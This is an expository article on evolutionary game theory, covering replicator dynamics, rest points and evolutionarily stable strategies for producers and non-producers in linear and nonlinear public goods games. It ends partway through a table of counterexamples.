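# Replicator dynamics of producers and non-producers in nonlinear public goods games

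## The public goods game and the replicator equation

In biology, a public good is something that some individuals make at a cost to themselves and that others nearby can use without helping to make it. Evolutionary game theory treats making the good and merely using it as two strategies, and studies which one spreads when the success of each depends on how common the other is. It usually models this situation as a public goods game. Theorists track the game over time with the replicator equation, a differential equation for the fraction of a population that uses each strategy. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983 (Hofbauer and Sigmund, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, 2003). It is still the most widely used equation in the field.

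Growth factors in tumours are an example of a public good. Some cancer cells secrete these molecules, which diffuse between cells and speed the growth of the cells they reach. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) gives the example of IGF-II in neuroendocrine pancreatic cancer. The secreting cell bears the cost of making the molecule, while its neighbours benefit whether or not they secrete any. *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods* (Archetti, 2018) calls the two kinds of cell producers and non-producers; much of the literature calls them cooperators and defectors. The group size n is the number of cells that share the molecule, including the cell under consideration, and is set by how far the molecule diffuses.

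Let b(j) be the benefit that each member of a group receives when the group holds j producers, and let c be the cost of producing. A producer in that group receives b(j) − c and a non-producer receives b(j), so within any group non-producers do better by exactly c, whatever the shape of b. Producers need not disappear, however, because each one also raises the number of producers in its own group by one. Whether this increases its own benefit by more than c depends on b and on who else is in the group.

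### Random groups

The model assumes a very large, well-mixed population, in which any individual is equally likely to share a group with any other. Groups of n form repeatedly at random, so a type's success depends on its mean payoff over all the groups it might join. Offspring always have their parent's type, or, where behaviour spreads by learning, imitators copy without mistakes. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, use the same equation for genetic inheritance and for learning.

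Now take one individual and look at the n − 1 others in its group. Each of them is a producer with probability x, the frequency of producers in the whole population, independently of the rest. The number i of producers among them therefore follows a binomial distribution:

p_i(x) = (n−1)! / (i! (n−1−i)!) · x^i · (1−x)^(n−1−i), for i = 0, 1, …, n−1.

In groups of five at x = 0.9, an individual's four co-members are all producers with probability 0.656. Three are producers with probability 0.292, two with probability 0.049, and none with probability 0.0001.

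The distribution is the same for a producer and a non-producer because the population is so large that setting one individual aside leaves x unchanged. In a population of finite size N, the two distributions differ slightly, because a producer has one fewer producer among its potential companions than a non-producer has. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement, then replaces the binomial.

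With i producers among the others, a producer is in a group with i + 1 producers and a non-producer in a group with i. Averaging over i gives the two mean payoffs:

W_C(x) = Σ p_i(x) · b(i+1) − c

W_D(x) = Σ p_i(x) · b(i)

Both sums run from i = 0 to n − 1 and carry the same weights, so the difference between them collapses into a single sum. Write Δb_i = b(i+1) − b(i) for the marginal benefit, the amount that one more producer adds when i of the others produce, and M(x) = Σ p_i(x) · Δb_i for its average over random groups. Then

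β(x) = W_C(x) − W_D(x) = M(x) − c.

This is the gradient of selection. It is positive when, at the current frequency of producers, the average benefit an individual gets from its own production exceeds the cost of producing.

### From payoffs to the equation

Payoff now has to become growth. Let P be the number of producers and Q the number of non-producers, and let each type grow at a common background rate g plus its own mean payoff:

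dP/dt = P · (g + W_C) and dQ/dt = Q · (g + W_D).

The frequency of producers is x = P/(P + Q). Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

dx/dt = (Q · dP/dt − P · dQ/dt) / (P + Q)² = P · Q · (W_C − W_D) / (P + Q)².

The background rate g has cancelled. Since P/(P + Q) is x and Q/(P + Q) is 1 − x, what remains is the replicator equation for two types:

dx/dt = x(1−x)β(x).

The cancellation requires the two types to have the same growth rate apart from the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, make this condition their main criticism of how biologists apply the equation. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology, in which interactions depend on how many individuals are present. If the intrinsic growth rates differ and the population cannot grow without limit, the equation for x still depends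 on total population size, so frequencies alone do not determine the dynamics.

Hofbauer and Sigmund write the equation in an equivalent form, in which the per-capita growth rate of a type's frequency equals that type's payoff minus the population average. For two types, the average is x·W_C + (1−x)·W_D. Subtracting it from W_C leaves (1−x)β(x), and multiplying by x gives the equation above.

The factor x(1−x) is the probability that, of two randomly chosen individuals, the first is a producer and the second a non-producer. Change requires a pair of different types, since an individual that replaces or copies another of its own type leaves the proportions unchanged. The factor is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at x = 0.1 and to zero at x = 0 and x = 1. Because it is never negative, it affects only the speed of change, and the sign of β(x) determines the direction.

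This is also why x = 0 and x = 1 are rest points, frequencies at which nothing changes, in every game of this kind. A population without producers has nobody to give birth to a producer and nobody to imitate, however profitable producing might be. But if a few producers arrive, the equation near x = 0 is approximately dx/dt = β(0)·x, so their frequency grows exponentially if β(0) is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Any rest point between 0 and 1 requires β(x) = 0, or equivalently M(x) = c.

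### Births, deaths and imitation

The derivation above assumed smooth growth, but real populations change one individual at a time. Hauert and McAvoy show that two quite different processes of this kind lead to the same equation.

The first is the Moran process, a model of births and deaths in a population of constant size N. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness comes from payoff through f = e^(wW), where w is the strength of selection; at w = 0 payoffs make no difference to who reproduces. With i producers present, their number rises by one if a producer reproduces and a non-producer dies, which has probability

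T⁺ = i·f_C / (i·f_C + (N−i)·f_D) · (N−i)/N.

The probability T⁻ of losing a producer has (N−i)·f_D in the numerator and i/N as its last factor. Put x = i/N and let N steps make one unit of time, roughly a generation. As N grows, dx/dt approaches T⁺ − T⁻, which works out as

dx/dt = x(1−x)(f_C − f_D)/F,

where F = x·f_C + (1−x)·f_D is the mean fitness. This is the adjusted replicator equation. When selection is weak, f is close to 1 + wW and F is close to 1, and the right-hand side becomes w·x(1−x)β(x).

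In the second process nobody is born or dies. A random individual compares its payoff with that of another random individual, the model, and adopts the model's type with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·gap)), where the gap is the model's payoff minus its own. Equal payoffs make this a fair coin toss, and a richer model tilts the coin towards copying. The gain and loss probabilities now differ only in the sign of the gap, and subtracting one from the other gives

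dx/dt = x(1−x) · tanh(w·β(x)/2).

The mean-field calculation in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) has the same form. The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as its argument and its absolute value never exceeds 1, so the speed of imitation is bounded however large the payoff gap. For weak selection it is nearly linear, and the equation reduces to (w/2)·x(1−x)β(x), which is the replicator equation at half the speed of the Moran version. At w = 0.1, ten units of time in the plain equation correspond to about 100 generations of births and deaths or 200 rounds of imitation. Both processes have the same rest points.

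The equation depends on the imitation rule. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, point out that the replicator equation follows if individuals copy only those with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. If they always copy those with higher payoffs, the right-hand side of the equation is discontinuous where payoffs are equal. With only two types, though, x still increases when β(x) is positive and decreases when it is negative.

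The replicator equation describes a finite population only under certain conditions. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, kept the random part of the process in their derivation and found that its size shrinks as 1/√N, which is one hundredth at N = 10,000. Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, rigorously proved the limit for the Moran process with payoffs from pairwise encounters. In their proof, N goes to infinity, the selection strength w goes to zero, and the time step shrinks in proportion to w/N, but N·w must still grow without bound. If N·w instead approaches a finite value, chance does not average out and the limit needs further terms. "Weak selection" in this literature therefore means that selection is weak per individual but still strong compared with the noise.

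### The linear game

The oldest version of the game makes the benefit proportional to the number of producers. Each producer puts c into a common pool, the pool grows by a factor r, and all n members of the group share it equally:

b(j) = r·c·j/n.

One more producer always adds the same amount, Δb_i = r·c/n, so the average over random groups is r·c/n as well, and x drops out of the gradient of selection:

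β = c·(r/n − 1).

The interesting range is 1 < r < n. Since r exceeds 1, a group in which everyone produces does better than a group in which nobody does, with (r − 1)c for each member against nothing. Since r is less than n, each producer gets back less than it put in. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, illustrate this with a laboratory game for six people. An experimenter gives each of them ten dollars, triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides the result equally. If all invest everything, each leaves with thirty dollars, yet every dollar invested returns only fifty cents to the person who invested it. (Real players tend to invest a good deal anyway, at least at first.)

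Because β is constant, the replicator equation has an exact solution. Take the log-odds of x, the quantity ln(x/(1−x)). Its rate of change is dx/dt divided by x(1−x), which is simply β. The log-odds therefore move along a straight line, and converting back to frequencies gives the logistic curve

x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1−x₀)·e^(−βt)),

where x₀ is the starting frequency.

With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, a producer contributes 1 and each of the five group members, including the producer, receives 0.6 from that contribution, so β = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The log-odds of producing therefore fall by 0.4 per unit of time. If 90 per cent of the population produce at the start, the log-odds fall from ln 9, about 2.20, to −1.80 after 10 units.

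| Time | Log-odds of x | Frequency of producers x | Mean payoff in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 10 | −1.80 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 15 | −3.80 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −5.80 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The last column is (r − 1)·c·x, which here equals 2x. Non-producers earn 0.4 more than producers throughout the decline, but as they spread, everyone's payoff falls, including their own. A non-producer earns 2.16 on average at the start and 0.34 after 10 units of time, much less than the 1.76 a producer earned at the start.

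Traulsen and colleagues found the same logistic curve for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoff gap between the types is also constant. They simulated 200 individuals, starting with 90 per cent cooperators as in the table, and compared the average of many runs with the formula. The deviation shrank in proportion to 1/N as they increased the population size N.

The formula still holds outside the range 1 < r < n. If r is greater than n, β is positive and producers take over from any starting frequency above zero, even though each of them still earns less than the non-producers in its own group. This is possible because β compares averages over all groups, and producers are, on average, in groups with more producers. If r equals n, β is zero and every frequency is a rest point. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and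 colleagues (2026) simulated 12,000 players in groups of several sizes and saw the jump from no producers to all producers at r = n, as the theory predicts.

The case r > n does lean heavily on the assumption that the population is much larger than the group. In a population of N, drawing companions without replacement changes the gradient to

β = (r·c/n)·(N−n)/(N−1) − c.

For n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and N = 200, the correction is small, changing β from −0.400 to −0.412. But when the group is the whole population, n = N, the first term is zero and β equals −c for every r. Hauert and McAvoy point out that selection then removes producers even when an individual would gain by switching to producing, because everyone shares the same pool and no group has more producers than another.

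The decline of producers for 1 < r < n is the textbook "tragedy of the commons", named after Garrett Hardin's essay. Archetti objects that biologists treat it as the normal outcome for public goods, although very few public goods in nature have linear effects. Hauert and McAvoy quote an earlier, stronger claim by Archetti and Scheuring that nobody has reported a linear public good outside the artificial ones of behavioural experiments. The linear result depends on Δb_i being the same for every i, which makes β constant. If the marginal benefit varies with the number of producers already present, β varies with x. It can then be positive at some frequencies and negative at others, so producers need not decline.

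## Why nonlinear benefits make the equation hard to solve

Theorists sort benefit functions into five shapes according to the sequence of marginal benefits Δb_0, Δb_1, …, Δb_(n−1).

A benefit is linear if all the Δb_i are equal. It is concave, with diminishing returns, if Δb_i falls as i rises, so the first producers add the most. It is convex, with increasing returns, if Δb_i rises with i. A sigmoid benefit is S-shaped, so Δb_i first rises and then falls. A step benefit is zero until the group has k producers and then takes its full value, so only Δb_(k−1) is nonzero.

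Archetti obtains all five from one function. It starts from the logistic curve

l(j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(h − j/n)))

and normalises it:

b(j) = (l(j) − l(0)) / (l(n) − l(0)).

The benefit now runs from 0 in a group without producers to 1 in a group of producers only, and c becomes the cost as a fraction of the largest possible benefit. The inflection h is the fraction of producers at which the curve is steepest, and s is the steepness there. As s approaches zero the curve straightens into the linear game, and as s grows it approaches a step. If h is close to 0, the steep part comes at the very start and only diminishing returns remain. If h is close to 1, only increasing returns do. For a group of five, the function gives these marginal benefits:

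| Shape | h | s | Δb_0 | Δb_1 | Δb_2 | Δb_3 | Δb_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any | near 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Concave | 0 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Convex | 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Step | 0.5 | very large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The classification also depends on group size. With h = 0.1 and n = 9, the logistic curve has its inflection point at 0.9 producers, which is less than one producer, so each additional producer adds less benefit than the one before. The game is therefore concave even though the curve is S-shaped.

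Some goods fit none of the five. Many cancer cells rely on glycolysis even when they have enough oxygen. The acid this produces helps the tumour as a whole, but too much poisons its own cells. Archetti models this with a benefit that rises along one S-curve and falls along another, so some of the Δb_i are negative.

### Saturating and S-shaped responses in biology

Most public goods in microbes and tumours are molecules, and their effect depends on concentration. Biochemists commonly describe such a response with the Hill equation,

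effect = C^m / (K^m + C^m),

where C is the concentration, K the concentration that gives half the maximum effect, and m the Hill coefficient. With m = 1 this is the Michaelis–Menten equation of enzyme kinetics, and the response is concave. With m above 1 it is sigmoid. Raising the concentration from K/2 to K lifts the effect from 0.33 to 0.50 if m = 1, but from 0.06 to 0.50 if m = 4. If each producer secretes the same amount, C is proportional to the number of producers and b(j) inherits the shape of the response.

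Archetti and Scheuring (2011) review evidence of nonlinear benefits in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*. In microbes, the benefit of shared enzymes, such as the invertase that yeast cells secrete to break down sugar, generally saturates as their concentration rises. The response becomes sigmoid when the enzyme that limits the reaction has several subunits with cooperating active sites. If signalling molecules control a pathway through a cascade of enzymes, the response can come close to an on-off switch. They also describe cooperative hunting and nesting in vertebrates as nonlinear.

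The evidence supports both concave and sigmoid benefits. Archetti and Scheuring (2016), in *Evolution of optimal Hill coefficients in nonlinear public goods games*, make a stronger case for sigmoid benefits. They let the Hill coefficient evolve, and it often reached intermediate or high values, some so high that the benefit was nearly a step function. They advise modellers to use a sigmoid or step function even when nobody has measured the benefit. This result comes from a model, though, and depends on whether individuals or the whole population control the output. Where someone has measured a saturating response, a concave function remains the better description.

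### Why the average group is not enough

The benefit at the average number of producers per group equals the average benefit across groups when the benefit function is linear, but the two can differ greatly when it is nonlinear.

For example, suppose each member of a group of three receives a benefit of 1 if the group has at least two producers, and nothing otherwise. At x = 0.4, groups have 1.2 producers on average, so the shortcut of calculating the benefit from the average predicts no benefit. In fact, 28.8 per cent of groups have exactly two producers and 6.4 per cent have three, so 35.2 per cent succeed. At x = 0.7, the average is 2.1 and the shortcut predicts that every group succeeds, but 21.6 per cent fail.

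Using the average number of producers also gives the wrong gradient of selection. At x = 0.4, an individual has on average 0.8 producers among its two companions. If it produces too, the average rises to 1.8, still below the two producers needed, so producing appears to bring only a loss of c. But an individual's choice determines whether the group gets the benefit whenever exactly one of its two companions produces, which happens with probability 2 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.48. Hence β(0.4) = 0.48 − c. When c is below 0.48, producers therefore become more common, although the average predicts that they decline.

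Peña and colleagues connect this to a common habit in evolutionary modelling, which is to let an individual's payoff depend on an average property of its group or population. In groups of moderate size one individual's change of behaviour can alter everyone's payoff abruptly, and the average hides this. The model therefore has to keep the whole distribution of group compositions, and this is what makes the algebra hard. (In large groups the proportion of producers varies less from group to group, and some approximation formulas make use of that.)

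### The algebraic obstacle

The gradient of selection is the average gain from producing, β(x) = Σ p_i(x) · d_i, where d_i = Δb_i − c. Each p_i(x) is a constant times x^i · (1−x)^(n−1−i), which is a polynomial of degree n − 1. So β is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, and unless it is zero everywhere, it has at most n − 1 roots between 0 and 1. Each root is an interior rest point, where producers and non-producers coexist and do equally well.

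For pairs of individuals this is easy. With n = 2 the gradient is a straight line,

β(x) = (1−x) · d_0 + x · d_1,

and it crosses zero at x = d_0/(d_0 − d_1) if d_0 and d_1 have opposite signs. Pairs also have only two marginal benefits, and an S-shape needs at least three.

Groups of three give a quadratic. In the example above the condition β(x) = 0 reads 2x(1−x) = c, and its solutions are

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)·√(1 − 2c),

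which Archetti and Scheuring give in their review. At a cost of 0.32 the rest points are 0.2 and 0.8. Groups of four and five lead to cubic and quartic equations, for which formulas exist, although they are unwieldy. Groups of six lead to equations of degree five, and Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve those.

Quite ordinary games run into Abel's theorem. Suppose a group of six needs three producers for a benefit of 1, and producing costs 0.2. One individual's choice matters only if exactly two of the other five produce, so the rest points satisfy

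10 · x² · (1−x)³ = 0.2.

A computer finds the two solutions between 0 and 1 at once, x ≈ 0.196 and x ≈ 0.631. But no expression in arithmetic and roots equals either of them. (Setting z = 1/x turns the equation into z⁵ = 50(z−1)³, which does not factor over the rational numbers and has exactly three real solutions. A standard theorem of algebra rules out a formula for any such equation.)

Some games can still be solved exactly because their polynomial simplifies. If a single producer is enough, an individual's choice affects the benefit only when nobody else in the group produces, and the equilibrium condition becomes (1−x)^(n−1) = c. Taking a root gives x = 1 − c^(1/(n−1)) for groups of any size.

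Knowing the rest points still does not give x as a function of time. For the game in groups of three with c = 0.32, the replicator equation is dx/dt = −2x(1−x)(x−0.2)(x−0.8). Separating the variables and integrating from x = 0.5 at time zero gives

t = 3.125 · ln((1−x)/x) + 5.208 · ln((x−0.2)/(0.8−x)).

This is exact, and it shows that producers need about 9.06 units of time to rise from 50 to 75 per cent. It answers the question the wrong way round, however, since it gives the time at which the population reaches a chosen frequency. To find the frequency at a chosen time one has to solve

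(1−x)³ · (x−0.2)⁵ = e^(0.96t) · x³ · (0.8−x)⁵,

an equation of degree eight, and this for one of the simplest nonlinear games there is.

In practice, researchers find the roots with software. Archetti reports that the "Reduce" command of Mathematica 11, a computer algebra program, solves β(x) = 0 on a laptop for groups of up to about 50. The results become inaccurate as n grows further, and for very large groups he considers the exact approach hopeless and recommends numerical methods. One likely reason for the inaccuracy is the size of the binomial coefficients, the largest of which is about 6 × 10¹³ for n = 50. When a program multiplies the polynomial out, terms of that order nearly cancel, so small rounding errors become large relative to the result.

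The population's state is a single number moving along a line, and the next section shows that it always approaches some rest point. The difficulty is finding where the rest points are and how many there are. Their number is easier to pin down than their positions, because the signs of the d_i give an upper bound on it that is often far below n − 1.

### How many rest points to expect

A game with two strategies and groups of n players can have at most n − 1 interior rest points. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) point out in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* that some games reach this limit, and that at most n/2 of these points can be stable if n is even and (n−1)/2 if n is odd. With m strategies, the maximum number of interior rest points rises to (n−1)^(m−1), whereas games between pairs never have more than one isolated interior rest point, however many strategies there are.

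Gokhale and Traulsen generated 100 million games for each setting, with payoffs drawn at random from a uniform distribution, to see how often games come near the maximum number of interior rest points. Games with many interior rest points were uncommon. With four players and three strategies, nine are possible, but only about 24 per cent of games had two or more. The chance of reaching the maximum fell as they added players or strategies.

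Han, Traulsen and Gokhale (2012), in *On equilibrium properties of evolutionary multi-player games with random payoff matrices*, replaced part of the counting with exact calculation, but their method solves the polynomial directly and so stops at four players. Duong, Tran and Han (2017), in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria*, avoided the need for a solution. Dividing β(x) by (1−x)^(n−1) and writing y = x/(1−x), the ratio of producers to non-producers, turns the condition for a rest point into

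Σ (n−1)! / (i! (n−1−i)!) · d_i · y^i = 0.

Every positive root y is an interior rest point, and mathematicians have studied the roots of polynomials with random coefficients for about a century. If the d_i are independent and normally distributed around zero, two-strategy games have the following numbers of interior rest points:

| Group size n | None | One | Two | Three | Mean number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
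| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.134 | – | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.277 | 0.483 | 0.223 | 0.017 | 0.98 |

Duong and colleagues also proved that the probability of the maximum number is at most 1/2^(n−1), which is below one in a thousand for groups of eleven. Their formula for the full distribution involves multiple integrals. They evaluated it for groups of up to five; larger groups require a lot of computation.

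The mean number of interior rest points is easier to obtain. Duong and Han (2014), in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, reduced it to a single integral for two strategies. Duong and Han (2015), in *Analysis of the expected density of internal equilibria*, proved that it increases with group size n, growing like √(n−1). Duong and Han (2023), in *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*, state more precisely that the mean is at least √(n−1)/2 and approaches √((n−1)/2) in large groups. In groups of 101, the mean is about seven interior rest points out of a possible hundred, and on average half of them are stable. The lower bound is the exact mean for a different class of games, in which payoffs depend on who does what as well as on how many do it, as when lionesses hunt in fixed positions.

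These numbers are based on random payoffs, which suit public goods poorly. If the d_i are positive with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, the chance of exactly one interior rest point in a group of three drops from 0.5 to 0.32. The simulations in *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials* gave the same leading growth for three different payoff distributions, but each payoff was independent of the others. In a public goods game the payoffs are closely related, because they all come from one benefit curve and one cost. *On the expected number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games* (2017) shows that the mean number of rest points falls as the payoffs a strategy earns in different groups become more correlated.

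*Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (2026) covers a related case, pairwise games within and between separate populations. It finds that drawing the payoffs at random gives different equilibrium statistics from drawing the coefficients of the replicator equation at random, even if both follow a normal distribution.

Duong and Han (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*, list the randomisation of established multiplayer social dilemmas among the field's open problems. Until someone solves it, random games are most useful as a baseline for comparing particular benefit functions. The sigmoid benefit differs clearly from this baseline because it allows at most two interior rest points, whether the group has three members or 101.

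## Rest points, Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable strategies

Some rest points are unstable. In the game with groups of three, a threshold of two producers and a cost of 0.32, the rest points are at producer fractions of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A population that starts below 0.2 loses its producers, and one that starts between 0.2 and 1 ends at 0.8. A population stays at 0.2 or 1 only if it starts exactly there, and even the smallest disturbance can move it away permanently.

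Two sets of concepts identify lasting states. Nash equilibrium and the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) come from game theory and concern payoffs, while Lyapunov stability and asymptotic stability come from the theory of differential equations and concern motion. With only two types, the ESSs are exactly the asymptotically stable states.

### Definitions for groups of n

Suppose an individual produces with probability p, where p = 0 is a pure non-producer, p = 1 a pure producer and anything in between a mixed strategy. If the others produce with frequency y, its mean payoff is

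W_D(y) + p·β(y).

This is a straight line in p with slope β(y), and it turns each definition from game theory into a condition on β.

- A rest point is a frequency at which x(1−x)β(x) = 0.
- A state x is a Nash equilibrium if no p earns more than p = x when everyone else produces with probability x. Since payoff is linear in p, this means β(0) ≤ 0 at x = 0, β(1) ≥ 0 at x = 1, and β(x) = 0 in between. The equilibrium is strict if every other p earns less, which can happen only at the ends, with β(0) < 0 or β(1) > 0.
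- A rest point x is Lyapunov stable if for every interval U around it there is an interval V around it such that trajectories starting in V never leave U.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and also attracting, meaning that all trajectories from some interval around it converge to it.
- A strategy x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, there is a positive share of the population, the invasion barrier, below which individuals playing y earn less than those playing x.

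For the last definition, let ε be the share of "mutants" that play y while the residents play x. The frequency of production is then z = (1−ε)x + εy, and the condition is

W_D(z) + x·β(z) > W_D(z) + y·β(z) for all positive ε below the barrier.

Textbooks usually give the ESS conditions for pairs, as Cressman and Apaloo (2016) do in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. The resident must do at least as well against residents as the mutant does, and if they tie, the resident must do better against mutants. Groups of n need up to n comparisons, as Broom and Rychtář (2016) explain in *Nonlinear and multiplayer evolutionary games*. The first compares the two strategies when all co-players are residents, the second when one co-player is a mutant, and so on. The resident must do better in the first comparison that is not a tie.

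The population interpretation of Nash equilibrium predates evolutionary game theory. John Nash described equilibria as resting states of a large population in a chapter of his 1950 thesis that he left out of the published version (Hofbauer 2000, *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*).

### Movement along a line

The velocity dx/dt depends only on x, so it has a single value at each frequency. This means x cannot reverse direction, because it would then pass the same frequency once rising and once falling. It therefore always rises, always falls or stays constant. Since x also stays between 0 and 1, it must approach a limit. That limit is a rest point, because a nonzero velocity there would carry x past it.

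There is also a quantity that never falls. Define

Φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ β(s) ds.

Along a trajectory its rate of change is β(x) · dx/dt, which equals

dΦ/dt = x(1−x)β(x)².

Φ increases over time except at rest points, so the asymptotically stable states are its strict local maxima, including an endpoint of the interval if Φ decreases away from it. Milchtaich (2017), in *Static Stability in Games*, defines stability without an equation of motion. A strategy is stable if the average change in payoff is negative as individuals switch one by one to a nearby alternative. In any population game with a potential, a function like Φ, the stable strategies are exactly the potential's strict local maxima.

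For a public good with a constant cost, the integral has a simple form. Let B(x) be the mean benefit in randomly formed groups of n. Its derivative is n·M(x), so

Φ(x) = (B(x) − b(0))/n − c·x.

The mean payoff in the population is B(x) − c·x. Selection instead increases Φ(x) = B(x)/n − c·x, in which the benefit has only one nth of its weight in the mean payoff. In the linear game with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the mean payoff is 2x and Φ is −0.4x, so selection reduces x, which raises Φ and lowers the mean payoff.

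Bukowski and Miękisz (2004), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, use another form of this idea. Every two-strategy game has the same Nash equilibria and ESSs as some game in which all group members receive the same payoff. For a public good, one such game gives every member b(j) − jc when j members produce, so each bears the costs of all the producers. Switching to producing when i others produce still changes one's payoff by Δb_i − c = d_i. The mean payoff in this substitute game is n·Φ(x) + b(0), and it does rise along every trajectory.

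### Why an ESS is an asymptotically stable state

The proof takes a few lines. Subtract the mutant's payoff from the resident's in the ESS condition, and W_D(z) cancels:

(x − y) · β(z) > 0.

The frequency z lies between x and y, and is close to x when mutants are rare. If a mutant produces more often than the resident, x − y is negative, so the resident does better if and only if β is negative just above x. If a mutant produces less often, the resident does better if and only if β is positive just below x. Hence x is an ESS if and only if β is positive just below x and negative just above it. At x = 0 only the condition above x applies, and at x = 1 only the condition below x applies.

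In the replicator equation, the factor x(1−x) is positive between 0 and 1, so if β is positive just below x and negative just above, the population moves towards x from both sides. It converges to x because there is no other rest point close by. For the converse, β is a polynomial, so unless it is zero everywhere, it has finitely many roots and therefore a single sign on each side close to x. If β is negative just below x or positive just above, a population that starts on that side moves away from x, so x is not asymptotically stable. If β is zero everywhere, the population never moves, so no state is attracting.

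Both properties are thus equivalent to β changing sign from + to −. Bukowski and Miękisz prove the ESS criterion in this form, but derive the equivalence less directly. They first show that ESSs and asymptotically stable states coincide in all games where group members receive equal payoffs, for any number of strategies and any group size. They then use the substitute game to obtain the two-strategy result.

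An interior rest point x is an ESS if β′(x) < 0. In groups of two or three, the slope must be negative at every interior ESS, but in larger groups it can be zero. For example, in groups of four, the gains (1/8, −1/8, 1/8, −1/8) give β(x) = −(x − 1/2)³, which has zero slope at 1/2 but still changes from positive to negative there, so 1/2 is an ESS. After a disturbance, the population returns to 1/2 more slowly than exponentially.

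Cressman and Apaloo note that for two strategies the result holds not just for the replicator equation but for any dynamics in which a strategy becomes more frequent if and only if it earns more than the other. It does depend on continuous time, however. Taylor and Jonker (1978) found that with separate generations an ESS can be unstable, because the population can overshoot it.

### From one mixed strategy to a mixed population

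At an interior ESS of 0.8, everybody produces with probability 0.8, whereas at a rest point of 0.8 in the replicator equation, 80 per cent of the population always produce and 20 per cent never do. The two can be compared because in both populations, when groups form at random, each of a player's companions produces with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A player who produces with any given probability p therefore has the same expected payoff in either population. Broom and Rychtář call this polymorphic–monomorphic equivalence.

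Populations can also be in between, with some individuals producing often and others seldom. Let s_k be the share of individuals that produce with probability p_k, and let y be the mean of these probabilities. Type k earns W_D(y) + p_k·β(y) and the average individual earns W_D(y) + y·β(y), so

ds_k/dt = s_k · (p_k − y) · β(y).

Multiplying by p_k and adding up over all types gives the change in the overall frequency of production:

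dy/dt = V · β(y),

where V is the variance of the p_k in the population. With pure types only, V is x(1−x) and the ordinary replicator equation returns. Peña and colleagues remark that models of a gradually evolving probability of producing have the same form, with a measure of genetic variance in place of x(1−x).

So the sign of β sets the direction of change whatever the mixture, and an ESS attracts the mean frequency of production in all these populations, provided that it lies within the range of the types present. Hofbauer and Sigmund include this condition in their notion of strong stability. In the three-person game above, if each member produces with probability 0.5 or 0.7, the mean frequency rises to 0.7 and stops short of the ESS at 0.8, because no one produces with a probability above 0.7.

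At the ESS, β is zero and all types earn the same payoff. Selection therefore determines the overall frequency of production but not how production is distributed among individuals. A biologist who finds 80 per cent of cells secreting at any moment must check separately whether the same cells always secrete.

### The folk theorem and the order of strength

Game theorists call the basic links between Nash equilibria and the replicator equation the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Hofbauer and Sigmund state it in four parts:

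- a Nash equilibrium is a rest point;
- a strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable;
- a rest point is a Nash equilibrium if some trajectory on which all strategies are present converges to it;
- a Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

They add that none of the converses holds. Their version covers pairwise games with any number of strategies, but they note that it extends to nonlinear payoffs such as those of group games.

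With two types the proofs are short. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium imply x(1−x)β(x) = 0, so every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. If x = 0 is a strict equilibrium, then β(0) < 0 and β stays negative just above 0, so producers decline there. The argument at x = 1 is the same with signs reversed. For the last two parts, a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium must be either x = 0 with β(0) > 0 or x = 1 with β(1) < 0. In both cases the population moves away from it once both types are present.

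Broom and Rychtář begin the first part of their version of the theorem with "If p is a Nash equilibrium, and so an ESS", which reverses the implication. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not ESSs. They give the correct direction a page earlier, in their account of the ESS conditions.

Putting everything together, the concepts for two types line up from strongest to weakest:

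strict Nash ⇒ ESS ⇔ asymptotically stable ⇒ Lyapunov stable ⇒ Nash ⇒ rest point.

None of the one-way implications can be reversed, and the table gives a counterexample for each. In every game except the linear one, groups have three members and each member of a successful group receives a benefit of 1.

| State | Game | Nash | Lyapunov stable | ESS | Strict Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | one producer is enough, c = 0.32 | no | no | no | no |
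| x = 0.2 | two producers needed, c = 0.32 | yes | no | no | no |
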